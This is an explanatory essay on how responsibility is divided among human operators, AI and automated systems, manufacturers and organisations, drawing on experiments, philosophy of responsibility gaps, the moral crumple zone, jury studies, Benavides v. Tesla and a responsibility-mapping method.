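Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated the human share of responsibility for a job in an Israeli dairy. When a sensor signals that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, the sensor on one of the 30 containers short-circuits and signals "empty" while the container still holds milk. Alerts are nevertheless right 99.975 per cent of the time, whereas operators estimated that their own judgement of which containers were full was right about 90 per cent of the time. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, the container is empty in 99.8 per cent of cases. On average, climbing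 up to look would then cost 748 shekels in lost production, while complying would cost about 11 in ruined milk. A rational operator therefore always complies, and the human share is zero.

Managers who read about a costly flush held the operator fully responsible. The calculation puts the operator's responsibility at zero, but it supports the operator less firmly than that figure suggests. It assumes the operator could only comply or climb the ladder. In the scenario the managers read, the shift manager had filled the container half an hour earlier, so calling the shift manager might have saved the milk. The calculation also uses the operators' average accuracy instead of what someone on that shift actually knew.

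### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty Tel Aviv students played quality inspectors who had to reject defective items, shown as rectangles on a screen. Forty per cent of the items were defective. These were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so students could not be sure which items were defective. A red or green light showed whether a machine had classed the item as defective. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one. For half of the students, the lengths overlapped heavily, which made them poor inspectors. Each student judged 100 items with a machine that was right 69 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right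 87 per cent of the time. The first 50 in each set were mainly for practice.

In a second experiment, 30 students who were poor at inspection worked with two machines of equally high sensitivity. One was set to match the students' priorities, while the other was set so cautiously that it flagged 65 per cent of the good items.

| Inspector and machine | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
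|---|---|---|---|
| Poor inspector, poor machine | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor inspector, good machine | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good inspector, poor machine | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good inspector, good machine | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: poor inspector, good machine | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: poor inspector, overcautious machine | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the measured share correlated at 0.98 with the theoretical share and at 0.94 with the felt contribution. These correlations compare six averages and show that the measures rose and fell together, but the measures could still differ in size. Poor inspectors with a good machine had almost four times their predicted share, and the second experiment reproduced this discrepancy. These inspectors overestimated their own judgement. Their sensitivity with the machine's help was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the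 machine alone, so they would have done better to follow the light every time.

The students' results show a milder form of the noise problem. Their share was higher because they interfered more, and their interference made the results worse. Douer and Meyer describe them as taking on more responsibility than was optimal, which is fair if responsibility means only causing the outcome. The comparison also partly answers the objection. A measured share far above the theoretical one is a sign that people are overruling a machine they ought to trust, which the measured share alone would not reveal.

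The three questions on "felt responsibility" asked students whether they had used the machine's indications, whether they had relied on them more than on their own abilities, and whether they could have done as well without them. This is narrower than the name suggests, because someone could report relying heavily on a machine and still feel answerable for the result. Most participants were also engineering undergraduates doing an abstract task with immediate feedback, and they lost only points for a mistake.

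### Single past events

An average is of limited use to an investigator with one accident to explain. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore added two measures for single events in which a person made the final choice. One concerns where the information came from. It requires three estimates of the situation: one based on the machine's output, one based on the person's own observations, and one that combines both as an ideal reasoner would. The human share is larger when the combined estimate is further from the machine's:

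Human share of information = D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, human)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The other measure concerns how reasonable the choice was, given the combined estimate. If U is an option's expected payoff, then:

Reasonableness = e^(U of the chosen option − U of the best option)

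In the worked example, a machine reports a signal that is present 20 per cent of the time. The report alone would make the probability of a signal 72 per cent, the user's own observation alone would make it 1 per cent, and the two combined make it 8 per cent. The combined estimate is a distance of 0.58 from the machine's and 0.16 from the user's, so the user supplied 79 per cent of the information and largely determined the decision. She rejects the report. A correct decision scores 10 points, a false acceptance loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20, so rejecting had an expected score of 7.6 and accepting −8.4. Her reasonableness score is therefore 1, although the machine's report turned out to be correct.

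This goes further towards answering the objection about noise, since someone who departed from clearly good advice at random would get a reasonableness score near zero. Both measures have weaknesses. The information share reflects what an ideal reasoner would have done with the evidence, so it would still be 79 per cent if the user had given her own observation no weight. The reasonableness score depends on the units of the payoffs. In the example, the score for accepting is about one ten-millionth, but dividing every payoff by ten raises it to 0.20 without changing the decision problem. The score reliably identifies the best option, but any value below 1 means little until someone has justified the payoff scale.

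Douer and Meyer suggest applying the measures to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. Its chief executive resigned because the bank had not acted on a warning from its own systems. Investigators would need to know how often those systems raised false alarms and how well staff could detect fraud without them. They would also have to put a value on each kind of error, and people might dispute those values as much as the blame.

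### Whether anyone could have prevented it

The dairy operator's share is zero, but the operator could have climbed the ladder and saved the milk, which is enough for responsibility on a counterfactual test. The test derives from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated in 1969 but argued against. He thought that someone who acts for their own reasons seems responsible even if another person was secretly waiting to force them to do the same thing. Researchers in this field nevertheless use the principle as a definition. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count someone as responsible for a bad outcome if they had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others went on to do.

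One of their examples is Naumov's uncle, who braked at a yellow light in front of a lorry that was too heavy to stop in time. He could have guaranteed that there was no collision by driving on, and the lorry driver had no way to guarantee this, so under their definition only the uncle is responsible. This seems backwards, since he was trying to obey the law and the lorry was presumably too close. The definition gives this result because it ignores duties and because the model starts when the light changes, after the lorry driver has chosen a following distance. As with the driver who falls asleep at the wheel, the answer depends on how far back the analysis goes.

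When several people are involved, all of them or none may count as responsible under the test. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles as an example. The president authorises a launch, and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible because any of them could have prevented it, which is called diffusion of responsibility. If there is no launch when there should have been one, there is a responsibility gap: nobody is responsible, because none of them could ensure a launch alone. The same applies to a weapon that fires only when both its software and its operator identify a target. The operator and the software could each have prevented a wrongful shot, but neither could ensure a necessary one. Jiang and Naumov suggest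 that, for now, responsibility for a machine's part should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers.

The order of decisions can change the result. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. The judges will disqualify the team unless Ann and at least one of the men wear the same colour, and each dancer turns up in a different colour.

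| How they chose | Who could have guaranteed a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody | Gap |
| Ann, then Bob, then Charles | Bob and Charles, by copying Ann | Diffusion |
| Bob, then Charles, then Ann | Ann, by copying either man | One person responsible |

Changing the order of decisions does not always help. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, whoever decided first. But each made the execution certain, which some logicians count as a separate form of responsibility called "seeing to it". Shi (2023) shows in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* that gaps remain even when both forms are counted. They disappear only when higher-order responsibility is also counted, roughly responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible.

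Votes also produce responsibility gaps. Suppose three experts vote by secret ballot to approve a system that later causes harm. None of them could have guaranteed a rejection, so none is responsible, even if the vote was 2–1 and either member of the majority could have reversed it by switching. Another causal measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss, gives each person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make this person's action decisive. Each voter scores 1/2 after a 3–0 vote, and each member of the majority scores 1 after a 2–1 vote. Douer and Meyer consider this measure unsuitable for designing systems because it applies to a known set of actions rather than the range of possible events.

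Naumov and Tao proved that, if everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure with two possible outcomes has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". This means that, however events unfold, one person can at some point secure either outcome alone. For example, a dean may decide a question or pass it to a committee. No committee member is ever individually responsible, but the dean always is, because the dean could have settled the matter either way. In a companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) proved that when people act in turn, avoiding diffusion also requires an elected dictatorship, and that with only two people, one must be a dictator from the start.

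The theorem about gaps requires someone to be responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. If only accidents matter, it is enough that one person can always stop the machine, even if she cannot make it proceed. But a proof that such a person exists assumes she has this power, and the model leaves out the time she needs to use it. Large procedures are also difficult to check, because an auditor has to determine, for every course of events, whether somebody had an action that would have worked whatever the others did later. Jiang and Naumov proved that we should not expect an efficient general method for this, even if everyone acts only once and in a fixed order.

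Naumov and Tao add that a responsible person must have known which action would work. If Bob must draw one of two straws without knowing which is short, it would be absurd to blame him for drawing the losing one, even though the other would have won. The dairy operator meets this stricter condition, because looking inside the container would have saved the milk whether or not the alert was true. But the dairy's figures imply about 144 alerts a day, and each inspection takes 15 minutes, so inspecting every container would take 36 hours a day. The operator could have prevented this particular loss, which is what the counterfactual test captures, but could not have followed a policy of preventing all such losses, which is closer to what the entropy measure captures.

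Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, combine probabilities with counterfactuals. They object to dividing blame by contribution, because this can penalise whoever does most of the work. They consider systems that decide alone when confident and otherwise ask a person, such as a language model that grades essays. They measure how blameworthy it is to introduce such a system by how much it raises the probability of error compared with people working alone, with a discount for efficiency. If people alone misgraded 4 essays in 100 and the combined system misgraded 6, the blameworthiness would be 0.02 before the discount.

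To assign responsibility for a single error, Qi and colleagues ask whether a person working alone would also have made it. If not, they hold responsible both the AI and whoever designed the rule for requesting help. If the person would also have erred, and the AI did ask for help, they hold the person responsible. The second assignment violates the principle that responsibility should not exceed ability, because they describe such errors as beyond the abilities of both human and AI. Their treatment of errors the person would have avoided is more convincing. If an AI misgrades an essay without showing it to the teacher, she could not have corrected the grade, but whoever set the threshold for asking her could have set it lower.

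## How observers, jurors and courts divide blame

The dairy's managers held the control-room operator fully responsible for a loss, although the operator's calculated share of the responsibility was zero. People who judge accidents seldom do such calculations, yet their judgements can decide who loses a job, a licence or a lawsuit. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish suspects that they put too much blame on whoever was closest to the machine when it failed.

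### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human operator who had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who act through it, such as its designers and managers. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose.

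One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. The backup supply was blocked by other valves, which a worker had left closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that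 the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and that the operators made the wrong decision because of misleading instrument readings.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which Airbus had already begun replacing on other planes because of icing. As a result, the autopilot disconnected and the software that normally prevents a stall stopped protecting the plane. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The wings eventually met the air at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the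 warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the control stick what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed while the other pulled. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports led with the pilots.

Elish also gives a structural reason why pilots are blamed. Under US certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself goes wrong, the standards do not count this as an autopilot malfunction, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

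The Air France case is the less convincing of the two. Elish herself writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, and the plane was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the trouble began. Whether they had "limited control" depends on how much one allows for panic, contradictory warnings and lack of practice at flying by hand. She also chose her cases to illustrate a concept, so they cannot show how often people assign blame this way.

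Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its software displayed an error suggesting that no dose had been given, so technicians repeated the treatment. The *New York Times* blamed the computer in a headline. Elish attributes this partly to how little the technicians could know, since only patients' complaints of pain suggested that anything was wrong, and partly to timing. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident, such as the 2018 Uber crash. Her claim is about public perceptions, especially in America, and doesn't cover legal liability.

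The person blamed need not be an operator. Google blamed other drivers for nearly all the early collisions of its self-driving cars. Many of those drivers had run into the cars from behind, and Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers expected. Walker-Munro and Assaad describe two cases in which people blamed the victim for breaking safety rules. Kenji Urada died in 1981 while servicing a hydraulic robot arm that was still switched on, and in 2022 a chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old opponent's finger.

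### When driver and car both err

Experiments can vary who made the mistake while keeping the harm the same. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave people short accounts of crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a standby driver, who was meant to step in if the main driver made an error. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some accounts, the main driver was on a safe course until the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing, so both were at fault. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility. The team combined these two ratings because they did not differ significantly, and also combined the ratings of the car with those of its manufacturer.

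When only one driver had erred, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, by about 63 points in the first study and 56 in the second. Whether that driver was a human or a machine made no significant difference. When both had erred, participants blamed the human more. The table gives the average ratings from the second study, in which 382 people judged the shared-control cars. The figures for humans are calculated from the published regression.

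| Who was driving | Rating of the machine and its maker | Rating of the human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 | No human driver |
| Machine, with a human on standby | 59.5 | 70.2 |
| Human, with a machine on standby | 48.5 | 72.8 |

The first study, with 786 participants, found a similar gap of about 17 points between humans and machines.

The middle row describes a car like a Tesla on Autopilot, and it fits Elish's account fairly well. People blamed the human on standby almost as much as the human who did the driving, despite the standby human's much smaller part in it. The other results limit her claim. A machine that erred alone received full blame, so people do not shield machines in general. In a third study, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the difference between humans and machines disappeared. The standby cases also differ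 from the ones Elish describes, because the standby driver neglected to act, while she is concerned with operators who could hardly have acted at all.

The experiments do not show why the machine gets less blame beside a human. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they were not excusing the machine as a weaker driver. They might have been counting errors. If one machine drives and another is on standby, the manufacturer has made both mistakes, but if a human is on standby, it has made only one. That could explain why the machine's blame rating falls, but not why the human's mistake in the same car attracts 11 to 24 points more blame.

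Awad and colleagues cite the first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016, as outside support for their finding. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry, but press coverage focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, for which investigators found no evidence. The crash only weakly confirms the results, because it was one of the reasons they gave for running the experiments. They also conclude that if jurors think as their participants did, lawsuits will put too little pressure on the makers of shared-control cars, and national safety rules may be needed.

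### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Legal researchers have also tested whether mock jurors think a doctor acts reasonably in following a machine. Some scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from taking unusual advice from AI, because courts favour standard care. In March 2020, Kevin Tobia and colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, and the doctor accepted or rejected it.

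*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American malpractice cases usually go to lay juries. In every version, the treatment had harmed the patient. Participants imagined themselves as a juror or medical expert and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

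| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

Among the Americans, doctors scored about 0.4 points higher when their choice matched the AI's recommendation, whichever dose they chose, and about 0.3 points higher when they gave the standard dose. A doctor who rejected standard advice therefore scored 0.71 points less than one who accepted it, a little under half a standard deviation. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, the two effects largely offset each other, so accepting or rejecting the advice made little difference. Tobia's team had found the same pattern. The German adults gave less weight to the AI's recommendation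 when the dose was non-standard.

The German doctors gave the AI's view more weight. When the AI backed the dose, they rated a non-standard dose as highly as a standard one. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups want doctors to follow both the AI and standard care. For the doctors, however, the test for that combined pattern was not statistically significant, and a simpler rule of following the AI fits their ratings about as well.

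Participants generally found it reasonable for a doctor to follow a machine's advice to give an unusual treatment, even though it harmed the patient, so the advice worked as an excuse. These results go against a broad reading of Elish, on which such a doctor would be an ideal candidate for a moral crumple zone. But participants rated only the doctor's conduct and could not blame the AI's developer or the hospital that had made the system its default tool. The study also had no version without AI, so it cannot show whether using AI makes a doctor safer from lawsuits overall. Each participant judged a written case alone, without hearing lawyers or deliberating. The analysis also excluded nearly half of the American participants because they did not finish or failed attention checks.

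If real courts judge similarly, a doctor who overrules the AI and is wrong risks more blame than one who agrees with it and is wrong. Doctors may then approve advice they doubt, which would weaken the independent check their hospitals employ them to provide.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it while the car went past a stop sign and through a junction at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla.

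In August 2025, a federal jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the judgment required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation reflects Tesla's share of the blame. The jury's percentages do not reduce the punitive damages, which punish Tesla for its own conduct.

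The plaintiffs alleged inadequate warnings and three design defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one when it could have blocked it there by location, the car checked attention through the steering wheel rather than with a camera, and its emergency braking responded only to obstacles in its own lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, accepts in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the jury agreed with the plaintiffs about these features. The jury published no reasoning, so it is not known how much each feature counted.

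The jurors also heard about Tesla's publicity. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video, mentioned in the judge's pre-trial opinion, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, thinks the verdict matters because jurors could weigh internal evidence and the marketing of Autopilot. Tesla thinks much of the same material misled the jurors. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) objected to the use of Elon Musk's predictions about future cars, evidence about other accidents and suggestions that the company had hidden data from the crash.

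Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention, and Tesla maintains that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. This is a strong objection to the theory about emergency braking, but a weaker one to the theories about location and monitoring, which concern whether McGee would have been driving that way in the first place. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he might have been readier to look up. Tesla replies that the plaintiffs' experts gave no good reason to think so. Nobody can know what McGee would have done in a different car, so the jury had to decide which account was more believable.

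Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, in a decision made public in February 2026. She held that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Chamber argues there that under Florida law a product should be judged by the technology of its time, and that these features were not customary in 2019. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and Florida's attorney general also filed briefs supporting Tesla.

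The punitive damages may be easier to overturn on appeal than the finding of liability. Tesla cites a Florida standard that requires "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter", and a 2025 state appeal ruling, *Tesla v. Banner*, which rejected punitive damages on evidence that Tesla calls materially identical. Tesla also argues that, even if the punitive damages are upheld, Florida caps them at three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $127 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

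McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear choice about his phone. The verdict is more informative about Awad and colleagues' prediction. Both driver and car had arguably failed, and the jury did blame the human more, but it also imposed a penalty large enough to matter to any manufacturer. The six years between crash and verdict may have contributed to this result, much as the long delay did in the Therac-25 case, because jurors saw evidence about the design that newspapers did not have in the first week. This is only one verdict, though, in a case that the plaintiffs considered strong enough to take to trial.

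### Assigned blame and deserved blame

Elish's definition says that people *misattribute* responsibility, which assumes some standard for attributing it correctly. An experiment can show whom people blame, but showing that they blame the wrong person takes a separate argument. One such standard is the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability and authority, which assigns blame differently from the headlines. The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to run the pumps but lacked the information to run them well, so blaming them for the meltdown breaks the rule. The rule does permit blaming McGee, who had both the ability and the authority to leave his phone on the floor.

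Blaming McGee does not clear Tesla. Years earlier, the company had its own ability and authority to decide where Autopilot would work and how closely the car would monitor its driver. The jury had to decide whether Tesla used them badly. If answerability does not shrink as more people share it, as Kiener argues, both McGee and Tesla could owe the victims a full account. Participants in Awad's experiments could express this because they rated each party separately, but a jury dividing compensation cannot, because its percentages have to add up to 100. Being assigned a third of the damages therefore does not mean that a party is only a third as blameworthy as it could be.

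Participants found it more reasonable for doctors to agree with the AI, and that may be sound if the AI is usually right. The scenario described the system as routine hospital equipment, so trusting it was sensible given what participants were told. But their answers are not evidence that doctors *ought* to defer to a particular AI whose accuracy nobody has checked.

### Blame as an incentive to pay attention

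One can argue that blaming operators saves lives, even if it is sometimes unfair. Someone has to watch the machine, and a person who expects to be blamed for a crash has a reason to keep watching. Machines cannot respond to blame, and Elish agrees that this makes it reasonable to hold humans accountable. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research on working with AI, warns of "moral outsourcing", in which people under stress hand their ethical and legal responsibility to a system that seems objective. Telling operators that the machine or its maker will take the blame could encourage this.

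The argument is persuasive for deliberate choices. A driver deciding whether to reach for a phone can consider the likely consequences, and a legal system that excused McGee entirely would remove one of those consequences. The argument is much weaker for lapses that nobody chooses. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases and that their skills fade when they seldom fly by hand. The Air France pilots' own lives were at stake, so the prospect of blame could hardly have given them more reason to fly well, and it could not have given them practice at recovering from a high-altitude stall.

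A doctor who fears blame may also focus on what a jury would think of her decision, at the patient's expense, and people who expect punishment may keep quiet about near misses. Neither Awad and colleagues nor Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether the prospect of blame makes anyone more careful, so their results don't show how large any benefit is.

If the threat of blame makes drivers careful, the threat of a large verdict should also make carmakers install better monitoring. Tesla and the Chamber predict instead that companies will withdraw safety features for fear of being sued when drivers misuse them. That could happen if courts punished companies merely for offering a feature that someone misused. It is less likely if a company can avoid liability by limiting where the feature works and checking that the driver is watching the road, because that would be cheaper than withdrawing it.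 A driver whose attention drifts has no comparable way to make himself safer, which is a reason to put more of the pressure on the company.

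## Assigning duties within and between organisations

A court can order Tesla to pay damages, but the company will monitor drivers better only if particular people there have that job, along with the time and authority to do it. A hospital or an air force that uses AI also has to divide duties among its staff and agree with its suppliers on who does what. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York have developed a way to map these duties, so an organisation can find missing or unworkable ones before an accident.

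### Actors, occurrences and arrows

The method starts from the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and the user has to specify every part. Porter and colleagues allow three kinds of actor: AI-based systems, individuals and institutions. "Is responsible for" can have any of their four senses, from assigned duty to legal liability. The seven kinds of occurrence are decisions, actions and omissions by people or institutions; the rough equivalents of these three in AI systems, which the user marks with an asterisk; and consequences, such as a collision.

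The asterisk in a software "omission*" is a reminder that an inquiry into blame has to extend to the people who built, approved or maintained the system.

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) turned the statement into a graphical notation. Each kind of actor has its own symbol, and occurrences are rectangles. The flow-chart symbol for a document represents a resource, which is something that one actor produces and another may use, such as training data or a warning. An arrow from an actor to an occurrence is labelled with the sense of responsibility. Other arrows show who uses a resource, who is subordinate to whom and who acts in another's place. In the simplest diagram, a car's software has the task of watching for pedestrians and produces a warning, which a safety driver uses in her task of preventing collisions. An analyst who marks the warning as late can follow the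 arrows to the driver, who then has less time to intervene.

### Building and checking a map

For a system not yet in use, a team of users, software engineers, safety specialists and lawyers first lists everyone who will operate or develop it. The team then lists what has to happen in operation and which resources this requires. From these, it works out which development tasks are needed. Finally, it draws arrows to show who is responsible for what.

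The team checks the map with a set of guidewords. For every occurrence, it considers whether the task might be missing, insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated or in conflict with another, early or late, or incorrect. Ryan and colleagues adapted the list from earlier work on modelling responsibility and from hazard studies, in which engineers consider, for example, what would happen if too much of a chemical entered a process. When a guideword reveals a problem, the team judges its effect on safety and adds, moves or changes a task.

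Porter and colleagues add criteria for assigning a duty fairly. The duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the holder's capabilities and support, and not conflict with the holder's other duties. Achievability is close to the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. The last criterion covers conflicts that this rule can miss, since a person may be able and permitted to do either of two jobs but not both. For example, an engineer may have to deliver a product by Friday and also make sure it is safe, when the tests will take until Monday.

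After an accident, the analysis follows a different order. Investigators choose the consequence they want to explain, trace its causes and add the duties each actor had. They then consider who meets the conditions for legal liability and who is morally responsible.

### Three case studies

Porter and colleagues applied this order to an invented collision at sea. An operator on shore sees that a crewless cargo ship is heading for a crewed vessel, but loses the connection before he can change its course. The ship's software takes over, but salt has built up on the ship's badly maintained cameras, so the software cannot classify the other vessel in time, and several seafarers die. The operator is not morally responsible for failing to send a command, because he had no way to do so. But while working through the diagram, Porter and colleagues noticed that he might have been able to alert the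 other crew, and they added this to the map as a new occurrence.

The case also shows how liability can fall on the actor who is easiest to sue. Tracing the software's failure to particular people could be extremely complicated, so the seafarers' families might prefer to sue whoever made or maintained the cameras.

Ryan and colleagues mapped the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona. The car's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path and warned the distracted safety driver too late. Four of their eight findings concern Uber, which analysed the risks poorly, lacked a safety culture, had deactivated an automatic braking system and did too little to check that its drivers were watching the road. No court tested Uber's liability for any of the four, because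 prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable and it settled with the family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Arrows on the map run from Uber's poor risk analysis through the late warning to the driver, whose task became harder because of others' failures.

On this map, Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because pressure to deliver may have left staff with little choice. The second judgement is doubtful, because that pressure might excuse the staff but much less clearly excuses the company that imposed it. The map uses one symbol for the company and its staff, since public documents do not name the individuals.

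The Uber map also relied on an accident report that had already identified the failures. Finding problems in advance is a better test of the method, so Ryan and colleagues applied it to a program they were developing. The program predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A clinician treats the prediction as a second opinion and may reject it.

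The map contained a box for good practice in developing medical AI, but no actor with the task of establishing it, because the available guidance was still in draft. Nobody had the task of checking the third-party software tools used to build the program either. Many unknown staff at different clinics had compiled the training data over several years, and some groups of patients were poorly represented. For several of these weaknesses, the proposed remedy was for the clinician to talk to the patient, consult the program's explanation and rely on her own expertise. The explanation might not help much, since similar factors could contribute to both high and low predictions. Ryan and colleagues concluded that a tool meant to help clinicians could lengthen consultations and increase the risk they bear.

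These findings are useful, but they come from the people who designed both the program and the method. Nobody has validated the results beyond expert and peer review. Ryan and colleagues suggest checking the map against a real incident if one occurs, since causing one would be unethical.

### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital buys a similar program to predict heart attacks in its diabetes patients. The hospital and all its figures are invented. A first map might contain these duties:

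| Duty | Holder | Authority and means | Guideword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the program on different groups of patients and report where it does badly | Developer | Has test data and specialists | None |
| Decide which clinics use the program and how long appointments last | Hospital management | Controls the budget and timetable | None |
| Investigate incidents and suspend the program if it is unsafe | Safety officer | Receives incident reports and may suspend it at once | None |
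| Check every prediction against the patient's history | Clinician | May overrule the program but has no time to check it | Overloaded |
| Compare predictions with what happened to patients over the next six months | Nobody | None | Missing |

The last duty is easy to overlook because each party can reasonably think it belongs to someone else. Management assumes that testing is the developer's job, but the developer cannot see the hospital's patient records. The safety officer investigates incidents that staff report. If the program wrongly classes a man as low risk and he has a heart attack five months later, he may go to another hospital, and nobody will report an incident. His clinician sees one patient at a time, so she would not notice that the program often fails for men like him.

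It makes sense to give this duty to the safety officer because she can already suspend the program. But she would be overloaded too unless management takes on the duties of giving her an analyst and access to the records, and the developer takes on the duty of telling her whenever it changes the software.

The clinician has a duty she lacks the means to carry out. She sees 12 patients for ten minutes each, and a proper check takes another four minutes, so checking every prediction would add 48 minutes to a two-hour clinic. She cannot change the clinic or the tool herself, but management could extend appointments to 14 minutes and have her see eight patients, pay a pharmacist to do the checks beforehand, or change the tool. Tom Lawton and colleagues, whom Porter and colleagues cite, recommend that hospitals use only AI that presents information without making recommendations until product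 liability law has changed.

Management's row has no guideword because there is nothing wrong with ten-minute appointments in themselves. The team sees the problem only when it follows the arrow from the timetable to the clinician's duty, so it could easily miss the problem if it worked from a list of job descriptions.

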